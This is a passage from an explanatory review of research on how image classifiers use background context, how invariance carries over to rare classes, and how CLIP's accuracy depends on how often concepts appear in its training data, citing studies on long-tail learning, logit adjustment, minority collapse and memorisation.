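Earlier work, such as *Noise or Signal* (2020), swapped the backgrounds behind objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied how well the objects fit their backgrounds. They cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes to make 1,137 empty scenes, and pasted other objects into those scenes. For example, they might replace a hen with another bird, which fits the scene fairly well, or with a television.

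To measure how well an object fits, they used the networks themselves. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each label, and two labels with similar lists get high scores from similar images. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists for the inserted object and for the object that originally occupied the scene, the distance between them is

D = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The distance is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers averaged it over ten networks.

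All 35 models tested became less accurate as the scene fit the object less well, losing 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-fitting and worst-fitting scenes. CLIP followed the same trend, so training on captions did not remove its dependence on the background. The models were 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate on objects against a plain background than on the original photographs. When shown scenes without the object, six representative models still predicted its label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels.

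The models relied mostly on the object, since they lost only 12 to 16 points of accuracy without any natural background but most of their accuracy without the object. Still, an unsuitable background lowered every model's accuracy.

Measuring distance with classifiers and then testing classifiers against it could make the result circular. Bersch and colleagues repeated the analysis with features from DINOv2 and other separately trained networks, and the decline remained. Its form changed when they took distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words or from CLIP's representation of text. Accuracy therefore depends more on how visually similar the two classes are to a network than on how closely people would relate them in meaning. Pasting also has side effects, such as odd sizes and visible edges, but the trend remained after corrections for these.

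Natural scenes mostly interfered with recognizing an unrelated object, while in some human-made scenes accuracy rose with distance. The researchers suggest that natural scenes are more uniform and so create stronger expectations. A forest appears with a fairly narrow set of labels in the training pictures, while a room can contain a much wider range of objects.

They also extracted a provisional label for each small patch of the picture from inside one vision transformer. In some of the errors, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer did not. A program that used these labels to revise the answer corrected 9.4 of these errors for every correct answer it spoiled, and raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. So in part of the failures, the network had detected the object but given the background too much weight. In most of the extra errors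 at large distances, however, few patches indicated the object.

Better networks sometimes depend on context as much as weaker ones do, or more. In Abbas and Deny's experiment, a normal upright background helped the weaker networks label a rotated object, while the strongest networks did better when the background turned with the object. Only the strongest networks improved when the researchers removed the natural background. They had apparently learned more about how objects and scenes usually go together, so an upright road made them less likely to label an upside-down jeep as a jeep.

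### When context is good evidence

People use context too. Biologists who can't identify an animal in one camera-trap picture look at the neighbouring pictures in the sequence. A classifier that ignored all context would do worse than one that used it well.

Probability theory gives a standard for using it well. Let o be the appearance of an animal and c the place where it stands. If the animal's appearance doesn't depend on the place once we know the species, then

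P(cow | o, c) / P(seal | o, c) = [P(o | cow) / P(o | seal)] × [P(cow | c) / P(seal | c)]

Suppose seals are 50 times as common as cows on a certain beach. If a clear photograph shows an animal whose appearance is 10,000 times as likely for a cow as for a seal, the odds are 200 to 1 that it is a cow. If the photograph shows only a dark shape in the distance, whose appearance is twice as likely for a cow, the odds are 25 to 1 that it is a seal. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the background determines only the second.

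Under the strict definition of invariance, a classifier's probabilities must stay exactly the same on any background. This requirement suits clear objects, because the background should then make almost no difference. But when an object is blurred or distant, the background is useful evidence, and a strictly invariant classifier would have to ignore it. Sound inference can therefore lose some accuracy on mismatched pictures, because the researchers who make them deliberately break the usual pairing of objects and backgrounds that the inference relies on.

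Context leads to errors when the classifier gives it too much weight or learns it from the wrong place. The vision transformer whose patches had detected the object, but whose answer followed the scene, probably gave context too much weight. The camera traps illustrate the other problem. Knowing that coyotes are common at one site helps the network there but misleads it at a site with the same kind of rocks and few coyotes, and the network can't determine from the training pictures how far the pattern extends.

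Even when a classifier uses context correctly, context can lower the probability it gives to rare objects. Pedestrians are uncommon on motorways, so a classifier may be right to give an indistinct upright shape there only a 5% chance of being a pedestrian. But that probability doesn't account for the harm a mistake could do. A driver who thought there was a 5% chance of a person ahead would slow down, and a driving system has to do the same, even though "pedestrian" is probably the wrong label.

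## Whether invariance learned on common classes carries over to rare ones

A network that has learned from thousands of pictures of cars to ignore lighting may not do the same for a street sweeper it has seen in only a few. In the tests with shifted photographs, networks ignored small shifts mainly in the kinds of picture they trained on. This suggests that the invariance won't carry over, but the tests used a collection without rare classes.

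### Characters with five examples each

Zhou and colleagues tested whether invariance carries over from common classes to rare ones using Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of small pictures of 49 handwritten characters from classical Japanese literature. They made three versions of it, each with a different nuisance transformation. They rotated every picture by a random angle in the first, replaced the black background with a random dark grey in the second, and thickened or thinned the strokes in the third. They transformed each picture only once, so the rotated training set had only five angles for a class with five pictures, but covered the whole circle for a class with thousands.

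They then deleted pictures until the class sizes formed a long tail. Each training set had 7,864 pictures, 4,828 of them in the largest class. A class's size was inversely proportional to the square of its rank, so the second class had about 1,200 pictures, and about twenty classes had the minimum of five. For each transformation, they built 30 such sets, each with the classes in a different random order, so the result wouldn't depend on which characters were common.

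To measure invariance, they compared a network's probabilities before and after a transformation. If P(j) is the probability of label j for the original picture and P′(j) is the probability for the transformed one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(P ‖ P′) = Σⱼ P(j) log [P(j) / P′(j)]

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a network with two labels gives a picture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it gives 0.8 and 0.2 after a slight rotation, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If it gives 0.2 and 0.8 after a larger rotation, the divergence is about 1.15. The expected KL divergence is the average over many random transformations and pictures. For these two rotations alone, the average would be about 0.59. Zhou and colleagues computed the expected divergence separately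 for each class, on pictures held back from training.

Like invariance itself, the measure does not depend on whether a prediction is correct, so a classifier that tends to label rare characters as the most common one would get a misleadingly high invariance score on them.

For all three transformations, the divergence rose as the classes got smaller, both in a small ResNet and in a simpler convolutional network. The networks were fairly invariant to rotation on characters with thousands of examples and much less so on characters with five, although rotating an image works the same way for every character.

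One possible reason the networks did worse on small classes is that they trained on them so rarely. To test this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with delayed resampling, which draws pictures in their natural proportions for the first 30 of 50 passes and equally from every class for the last 20. Resampling made the networks more invariant at a given class size, but the small classes still did worse. For a class with five pictures, resampling shows the network those pictures more often but adds no new angles.

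Another control separated the number of original pictures from the number of transformed copies. Every class started with only five originals, and the researchers enlarged some classes by adding more transformed copies of them. The trend was the same, so the network doesn't need many originals to become invariant on a class, but it does need many transformed versions. This control didn't rule out an effect of class frequency, because the larger classes still had more training pictures in total. The resampling result suggests that frequency accounts for only part of the trend.

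### Learning the transformations separately

If a classifier doesn't apply what it has learned about common classes to rare ones, engineers can try to transfer it with a second model. In a method called generative invariance transfer, Zhou and colleagues train an image generator on the whole long-tailed dataset without labels. The generator takes a picture and produces variations of it, such as the same character on a lighter background. Because it never receives the class, it has to learn changes that suit pictures in general. The researchers then train the classifier with resampling and replace about half the pictures in each batch with generated variations that keep their original labels. In most experiments, they replace pictures only in classes below a certain size.

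The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so a class with five training pictures counts as much as one with thousands. The last two columns give results for a modified loss that enforces a wider margin between the correct label's score and the others when the correct label is rare.

| Long-tailed training set | Resampling | With generated variations | Resampling and wider margins | With generated variations |
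|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background shade | 42.2% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Characters, stroke thickness | 39.5% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 42.7% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0% | 17.4% | 20.5% | 22.0% |

The gains are large for characters and traffic signs and small for the more varied collections. The method gave no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their generator wasn't powerful enough to vary these photographs without damaging the features that identify the species. Even on traffic signs, the result depends on not using generated pictures for the common classes. When the researchers used them for every class, accuracy with plain resampling fell from 75.2% to 66.2%.

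On the two CIFAR sets, a standard program of hand-designed image alterations did better than the generator with ordinary cross-entropy and slightly worse with the wider margins. The researchers also left out rotation because they knew of no generator of this kind that had learned it. The generator therefore has not been shown to help with unusual poses, which are among the hardest changes for classifiers.

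In the experiment on characters, the generator learned from the same long-tailed set of pictures as the classifier, and training on its variations made the classifier's invariance more even across common and rare classes. So the pictures of common characters contained enough information to help with the rare ones, but ordinary training did not use it.

### Why the rule does not spread

Zhou and colleagues left open why classifiers behave this way. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer an explanation based on a simpler task. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight evenly spaced angles, but left out the upright images of one digit. A network that had learned from the other nine digits that rotation doesn't change a digit's identity should recognise the omitted images.

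They tried a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and withheld each of the ten digits in turn. All three types did considerably worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test pictures. Training for more than 1,000 passes didn't help. Using more angles did, and with enough of them the networks succeeded. (An upside-down 6 is a 9, so rotation isn't a perfect nuisance transformation for digits, but that affects the ordinary test pictures too.)

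The explanation relies on a mathematical result about networks with infinitely many units in each layer. Training such a network amounts to a much simpler method, in which the score for a new picture x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The network's design fixes the similarity function k in advance, and training chooses only the weights aᵢ. Training on the nine other digits can change those weights, but it can't make an upright 5 and a sideways 5 more similar under k. The network labels the upright 5 correctly only if the 5s at neighbouring angles are similar enough to it to outweigh the upright pictures of other digits. With eight angles, the nearest 5 is 45 degrees away, but with 36 it would be 10 degrees away, and the network could label the upright 5 correctly without any general knowledge of rotation.

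The theory only approximates real networks, which have a finite number of units and whose similarities change during training. Perin and Deny still found that it matched the behaviour of ordinary networks on the rotated digits. It also fits the case where networks do generalise. If the design already builds in a transformation, as a suitable convolutional design does for shifts, the transformed pictures are alike under k from the start. However, all of these networks were trained only on digits, and a network first trained on millions of photographs may begin with a far better similarity function.

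### Networks that do carry invariance to new classes

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, reached a more favourable result. They rendered 3D models as plain grey objects on black and trained convolutional networks on ten classes, such as benches, buses and clocks, with 250 objects in each. For each network, they varied only one of the objects' position, size, rotation in the picture, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They then tested the networks on ten classes not used in training, including airplanes, chairs and guitars.

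One network learned to judge whether two pictures showed the same object. On the new classes it was right more than 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing, for every change except viewpoint. On photographs of real objects, its accuracy fell by about a further 4 points for most changes and about 16 for viewpoint. Biscione and Bowers also examined the internal representations of seven ordinary classifiers, for instance by checking which of five transformed objects was closest to a given one. These representations also became strongly invariant on new classes, after training on as few as 50 objects.

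The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Biscione and Bowers tested whether a network represents two views of a new object as alike. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it keeps giving the right probabilities, which also requires the network to connect those views with a label that has only five training pictures. In Zhou and colleagues' training sets, a transformation can also become evidence about the label. If none of the five pictures of a rare character is upside down, every upside-down picture belongs to some other class, and a network can lower its loss slightly by using that coincidence. Biscione and Bowers's training set avoided this because every class covered the full range of transformations.

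The earlier layers of a network can therefore carry an invariance over to rare classes even if the label scores do not. In their test, Biscione and Bowers avoided retraining their classifiers on the new classes because the networks might have lost the invariance. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, a 2023 paper on large pretrained networks, similarly argues that heavy fine-tuning, meaning further training that changes much of the network, hurts performance on long-tailed data.

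Recent evidence on pretrained networks is encouraging but indirect. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares vision transformers on photographs of faces and finds that pretraining made their representations more invariant to attributes such as hair. The comparison relies on two-dimensional plots of the representations, which can distort distances. *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (2025) treats the pictures of each class as a cloud of points in the representations of CLIP and DINOv2. It finds that the more similar two classes are, the more similar the shapes of their clouds, especially in DINOv2. An engineer with few pictures of a rare class can therefore estimate its spread from that of a similar, well-photographed class.

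That would probably help more with a street sweeper, which resembles a lorry, than with an object that doesn't resemble any common class. Both results concern how the representations are arranged, so they don't establish that a rare object keeps its label when the light or the pose changes, which is what the KL measure tests.

### The pull of common classes

A network can also get a rare object wrong for a reason that has nothing to do with invariance. Cross-entropy training pushes its probabilities towards the true proportions in the training set, and those depend on how common each class is. Suppose an unclear picture is six times as likely to come from a street sweeper as from a car, but the training set has 30 cars for each sweeper. (These and the other sweeper numbers below are illustrative.) By the same arithmetic that applies to a cow on a beach,

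P(sweeper | x) / P(car | x) = 6 × 1/30 = 1/5

The probability of a sweeper is 1 in 6, so the network labels the picture "car" even though the picture alone is stronger evidence for a sweeper. A network with perfect concepts of both vehicles would produce the same label.

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, remove this effect by changing the scores, which engineers also call logits. If πⱼ is the share of training pictures with label j, they replace the score zⱼ with

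zⱼ − log πⱼ

In the example, the sweeper's score starts 1.61 below the car's, because log(1/5) = −1.61. The adjustment raises it by log 30, or 3.40, relative to the car's. The sweeper is now ahead by 1.79, which is log 6, so its probability is 6 in 7. The adjustment leaves only the evidence from the picture. Engineers can apply it to a finished network or build it into the loss during training.

This increases errors on the common class. Suppose a test has 100 sweepers and 3,000 cars, and that 60% of the sweepers and 10% of the cars give the same unclear picture, again a ratio of 6 to 1. Suppose also that the network labels all the clear pictures correctly.

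| | Sweepers wrong | Cars wrong | Total errors | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 60 of 100 | 0 of 3,000 | 60 | 30% |
| Adjusted scores | 0 of 100 | 300 of 3,000 | 300 | 5% |

The adjustment multiplies the total number of errors by five but cuts the balanced error, which is the error rate averaged over classes, to a sixth. If sweepers are as rare on the road as in the training set, the original network makes fewer mistakes, and the adjusted one makes sense only if missing a sweeper is much worse than mistaking something else for one. Menon and colleagues note that one can extend the method to weight some kinds of error more heavily than others.

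They tested it on four long-tailed collections. The table shows the balanced error.

| | Ordinary training | Adjusted afterwards | Adjusted in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

The adjustment helps everywhere, but most of the error remains. A ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet collection misclassifies about 24% of the test pictures. Training on the long-tailed version adds about 29 percentage points of error, and the adjustment removes about four of them. The comparison is rough, since the long-tailed version also has fewer pictures overall. But it suggests that class frequency explains a fairly small part of the difficulty with rare classes, and that most of it comes from having too few pictures to learn how the objects vary.

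*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a drop in accuracy on common classes when two methods of compensating for class frequency are combined. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100, a network trained with logit adjustment scored 62.4% on the classes with many examples and 26.1% on those with few. Adding class-balanced resampling raised accuracy on the rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it on the common ones to 48.7%, and overall accuracy also fell, because the two methods together overcorrect.

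Logit adjustment assumes that each class has the same mix of pictures in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that scarce data undermine this assumption, because a handful of pictures can't represent the whole range of a tail class. If all five training sweepers stood in sunlight, a sweeper at dusk may get a low score because it looks unfamiliar, and subtracting log πⱼ can't teach the network what sweepers look like at dusk. The method also assumes that the network has learned exactly the training frequencies. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the frequencies from the network's own average predictions. This correction added between 0.2 and 1.7 points of accuracy to a range of existing methods on ImageNet and iNaturalist.

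### When rare classes become indistinguishable

Class imbalance can also make a network confuse rare classes with one another. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studied how the last layer's weight vectors, one for each class, are arranged when some classes have many more training examples than others.

Fang and colleagues studied a simplified network. They kept only the last layer, which has a list of weights for each class, and let training choose the representation of each training picture freely, within limits on the average size of the weights and representations. They also assumed that training continues until the loss is as low as possible, and that there are only two class sizes. When all classes are the same size, the lists of weights point as far apart as possible, with about 96 degrees between any two if there are ten classes.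 As the ratio of large to small classes grows, the lists for the small classes move closer together. Beyond a certain ratio these lists coincide, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse, and the network gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the picture.

It happens because the total loss is a sum over all the training pictures. If five classes have 1,000 times as many pictures as the other five, the rare ones supply about 0.1% of the training set. With a limited budget of weights, the training program lowers the total loss most by separating the common classes, even if it stops separating the rare ones. The proof covers only the limit in which the ratio goes to infinity. The evidence that the lists coincide at a finite ratio comes from numerical calculation.

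Fang and colleagues then found the collapse in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a set of clothing pictures. With seven common classes, an 18-layer ResNet collapsed fully on CIFAR-10 at the extreme ratio of 5,000, which left one picture in each rare class. But the rare classes' weights moved closer together well before that point. Training routinely penalizes large weights, and a stronger penalty made the collapse happen sooner.

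In another experiment, they kept five or six pictures in each rare class and increased the number in each common class from the same five or six to 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes fell, although it should have risen if the common classes had taught the network something general. The networks labelled many of the rare objects as common ones, so a bias toward predicting common classes probably explains much of the fall. The result therefore doesn't show that the internal representation got worse, but it does show that extra pictures of common objects can make a classifier less reliable on rare ones.

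Copying the rare pictures many times raised accuracy on rare kinds of clothing from 20.3% to 57.2% for a VGG network with five common and five rare kinds, but only from 5.5% to 8.1% for the ResNet with three rare kinds. Making 1,000 copies, enough to balance the classes completely, never gave the best test accuracy. Logit adjustment after training would not separate equally rare classes that had fully collapsed, because it adds the same amount to scores that are already equal.

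### Memorising single examples

A common class can also contain rare cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed against the sky. He cites annotations of a large picture collection in which the ways a bus or a person is partly hidden follow a long tail, with a few common patterns and many rare ones. A pedestrian in an odd costume would belong to a rare subpopulation of a very common class.

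Feldman says that a learner memorises an example's label to the extent that it needs that example to get it right:

mem(i) = P(right on i, trained with i) − P(right on i, trained without i)

If a network labels a picture correctly 95% of the time when the picture is in the training set and 10% of the time when it isn't, the picture's memorisation value is 0.85. Engineers usually regard memorisation as a fault, because a memorised label may be an error or an oddity that will never recur. Feldman argues that on long-tailed data a learner has to memorise labels to come close to the best possible accuracy.

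Suppose a training set of n examples contains exactly one from some subpopulation. Memorising its label helps the learner classify other members if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, but gains nothing if the subpopulation is so rare that no other member will ever appear. One example isn't enough to tell which is true. If the data have many subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n, the learner does best by memorising all the single examples, including the useless ones.

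He calculates the added error for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where each subpopulation's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

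Feldman's argument needs several assumptions. The frequencies must have a long tail, with substantial weight near 1/n, and the learner must not know in advance which subpopulations are frequent. The observed label must be more likely to be right than any other. Getting one example right must also help with others from the same subpopulation, which Feldman thinks likely for deep networks but doesn't prove. Finally, the learner must be unable to work out the label from the rest of the data. The more a network's invariance carries over, the less it has to memorise, because a classifier that had learned from cars and lorries what an overturned vehicle looks like could label an overturned bus without having trained on one.

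Later work qualifies the result without overturning it. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that networks probably memorise nearly all the examples in the tail, but only some of these improve predictions on test images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorisation can help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

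The theory gives engineers a reason to be careful with methods that limit memorisation, such as compressing a network or training it so that it can't reveal personal data. Feldman's analysis implies that these methods can reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones, and average accuracy over all test pictures may hide the difference.

Memorising can't help with subpopulations that have no training examples. In Feldman's numerical example, even the best possible learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong because they come from such subpopulations. Developers of driving systems can shrink that share by searching their recordings for rare cases and labelling them. For cases that still have no training example, a classifier depends entirely on what carries over from other objects.

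## Rare concepts in models trained on web images

Training on far more pictures would leave fewer cases with no training example, and it might also change what a network learns. A defender of object concepts could respond to the example of the cat with elephant skin by arguing that ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs are too few. They could add that no texture or background reliably goes with an object across hundreds of millions of varied pictures, so a network may have to learn the object itself. CLIP is a good test of this argument because it learns from captioned web pictures, and researchers can search public collections of such pictures to count what they contain.

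### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP, which the company OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, v. CLIP scales both lists to length 1, so their product u · v, the similarity, is highest when they point in the same direction. The training program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and computes the probability that the model gives to each picture's own caption:

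P(caption i | picture i) = exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ)

This is the softmax again, with the captions in the batch as the labels. The small number τ controls how much a difference in similarity matters. The loss is the cross-entropy, averaged with the same calculation from captions to pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained CLIP models with batches of 33,600 pairs. A batch that large probably contains many dogs, so the word "dog" alone won't identify the right caption, and the model has to use the breed, the style or the setting as well. This favours detailed representations, but it also rewards using the background, which captions often mention.

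To use CLIP as a classifier, an engineer puts each label in a sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the label whose sentence CLIP rates most similar to the picture. If the temperature τ is 0.01 and the similarities are 0.30 for "dog" and 0.27 for "wolf", the odds favour "dog" by e³, or about 20 to 1. The engineer can change the labels without retraining the model. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples for the task, although it may well have trained on captioned pictures of the same objects.

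CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million pictures, labelled 63.4% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly in the version that Mayilvahanan and colleagues list. It scored 31.4% on photographs that researchers had picked because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and 44.1% on ObjectNet. On a set of sketches of the ImageNet classes, it scored 42.3%. A network trained on ImageNet alone would be expected to get only about 14% of those sketches right, even if it scored 68% on the photographs. A line drawing of a cow doesn't show the animal's hide and usually has no meadow, so the sketch result looked like good evidence that CLIP had learned a concept that holds across styles.

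### Counting what the model trained on

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked how CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends on the number of training pictures that contain it. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly class names and nouns from captions, from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in five public collections of captioned pictures. The collections ranged from 3 million pictures to 400 million in the largest, LAION-400M.

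Their program reduced the words in the captions to a basic form, so that "dogs" counted as "dog", and indexed the captions by word. For a two-word name, such as "tropical kingbird", it kept only captions with both words. But a caption can leave out things that are in the picture or mention things that aren't, so the researchers also ran an image-tagging model called RAM++ on the pictures. They counted a picture towards a concept only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the model's tags. In 5% to 36% of the picture-caption pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

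They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, of which ten were CLIP models and 24 generated images from text. For the CLIP models, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of pictures, n:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Suppose that b is 10 percentage points and that a concept with 100 pictures has an accuracy of 20%.

| Training pictures of the concept | Accuracy | Pictures needed for the last 10 points |
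|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | |
| 1,000 | 30% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 900,000 |

Each tenfold increase adds the same 10 points, so each additional point takes more images than the last. Doubling the whole collection would add only about 3 points to every concept, because log₁₀(2) is 0.3. Collecting more images from the web wouldn't change the balance between common and rare concepts much either. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and concept counts in different collections correlated at 0.63 to 0.97, even though the images had been selected in very different ways.

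The steady rise fits the prediction for a learner of appearance statistics, and also Feldman's argument about memorising. The fit is looser than it first appears, because a logarithmic curve on an ordinary scale also rises steeply over the first few pictures, as expected if models learn invariant object concepts. But average accuracy didn't level off early, which counts against that explanation. The test also depends on words, so a model might represent wormsnakes well and still fail because the word "wormsnake" rarely appeared in its training data.

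### Rare, or just difficult?

A common concept is more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, and this similarity could produce the trend by itself. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell considerably, but it still rose with the logarithm of the count. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures with generated captions.

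The difficulty of the concepts themselves is harder to rule out as an explanation. Tropical kingbirds are rare in web captions, but they also look very similar to some of their relatives, so a classifier might confuse them even after training on a million examples. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with Japanese characters by shuffling which characters were common, which can't be done with the web. The generated pictures come closest to such a shuffle, because their makers chose a different mix of concepts, and some that are rare on the web may be common there. If difficulty explained everything, the trend should have weakened. How much this proves depends on how different the mix was. Frequency reliably predicts accuracy, but the size of its own effect is uncertain.

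Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts in the collections, including eggnog, wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds. They downloaded 130,000 pictures and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Again, it is uncertain how much of this is due to rarity, since a list with many similar species may be hard for other reasons. Three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion also often drew the wrong thing when asked for an ocarina (a small wind instrument) or a chuck-will's-widow (a bird).

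The results for larger models are more encouraging. Among them, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. At that rate, a 20-point gap between the two scores at 60% ImageNet accuracy would shrink to about 8 points at 80%. Larger models often train on larger collections, so the improvement may come from having more images of rare concepts, such as wormsnakes, in the training data. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed further since then.

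### Near-copies and drawings in the training set

CLIP may be accurate on sketches simply because the web, and so its training data, is full of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-copies in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with near-copies in that dataset, but only 35% of those with no similar image there.

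To measure how much near-copies of the test sketches help CLIP, researchers removed every picture from a web collection that was more similar to a test sketch than the closest picture in ImageNet's training set was. They measured similarity with the image encoder of another CLIP model. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full collection. That is still about 30 points above what one would expect from a network trained on ImageNet, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

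But deleting pictures that resemble a particular sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches, including sketches of cats and cars. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) found that at least 6.4% of the pictures were still drawings, paintings or other renditions after the earlier study had removed everything too similar to any of six tests. They therefore removed whole styles instead. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and used them to train classifiers that separated photographs from renditions, strict enough that about 98% of the selected pictures were of the right kind. This produced 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models on equally large collections that mixed photographs and renditions in different proportions.

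| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. At every training set size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images, a model trained only on photographs had about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on random web pictures on most of the rendition tests. There was therefore no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap.

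The two studies are consistent. CLIP doesn't need a copy of the test sketch in its training data, but it does need many drawings. This counts against the claim that CLIP learned what a cow is from photographs and then recognised cows in drawings. Photographs still helped, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

### New combinations of familiar things

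If CLIP can learn from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats to recognise a sketch of a dog, it has at least partly separated the object from the style. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. It matters for rare objects because even a huge image collection will lack most combinations of object and condition.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training CLIP models on datasets whose contents they controlled. They started with captioned images, nearly all photographs, and added images in other styles, such as paintings and clip art. The table shows the models' accuracy on sketches of a fixed set of object classes. All the models trained on photographs of these objects, but only the last also trained on sketches of them.

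| Training pictures | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other objects on the label list | 19.2% |
| Photographs, and sketches of objects not on the label list | 27.1% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of other objects on the label list | 28.1% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of objects not on the label list | 36.9% |
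| Photographs, all styles, and sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

The model did much better on sketches when its training included several other styles, even though it had never trained on a sketch. This is evidence that it can recognize an object in a new style. The best model trained without sketches of the tested objects closed about 70% of the performance gap between training on photographs alone and full training.

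More surprisingly, sketches of other objects on the label list didn't help at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using drawn style as a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a cat, a car or another listed object, the model learns to treat the style itself as evidence for those labels and gives them to a sketched dog too. Sketches of objects outside the list avoid this because the wrong labels they favour aren't available in the test. A model might mislabel a rare object in a condition such as fog for the same reason, if that condition occurs in training only with common objects.

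The models almost completely failed to recognise very simple doodles of objects whose doodles were not in the training set. One model labelled 1.7% of such doodles correctly, compared with 50.7% for objects whose doodles it had trained on. Removing words such as "doodle" from the training captions brought the final representations of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on objects without training doodles was still only 0.7%. Earlier in the network, doodles shared fewer of the important units with other styles than those styles shared with one another. Similar final representations therefore don't show that a network processes an object in the same way across styles. The training sets had at most about 10 million pictures, so although the experiment shows which conditions help, it doesn't measure how well the largest models do.

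Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested existing CLIP models on finding the picture that matches a caption. In 17% to 44% of the captions, depending on the training set, the objects had all appeared in training but never all together. The models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. In the reverse task, finding the caption for a picture, they did only slightly worse.

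Success on a new combination also depended in a regular way on how common its objects were. Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the counts, which for two objects is

n = √(n₁ · n₂)

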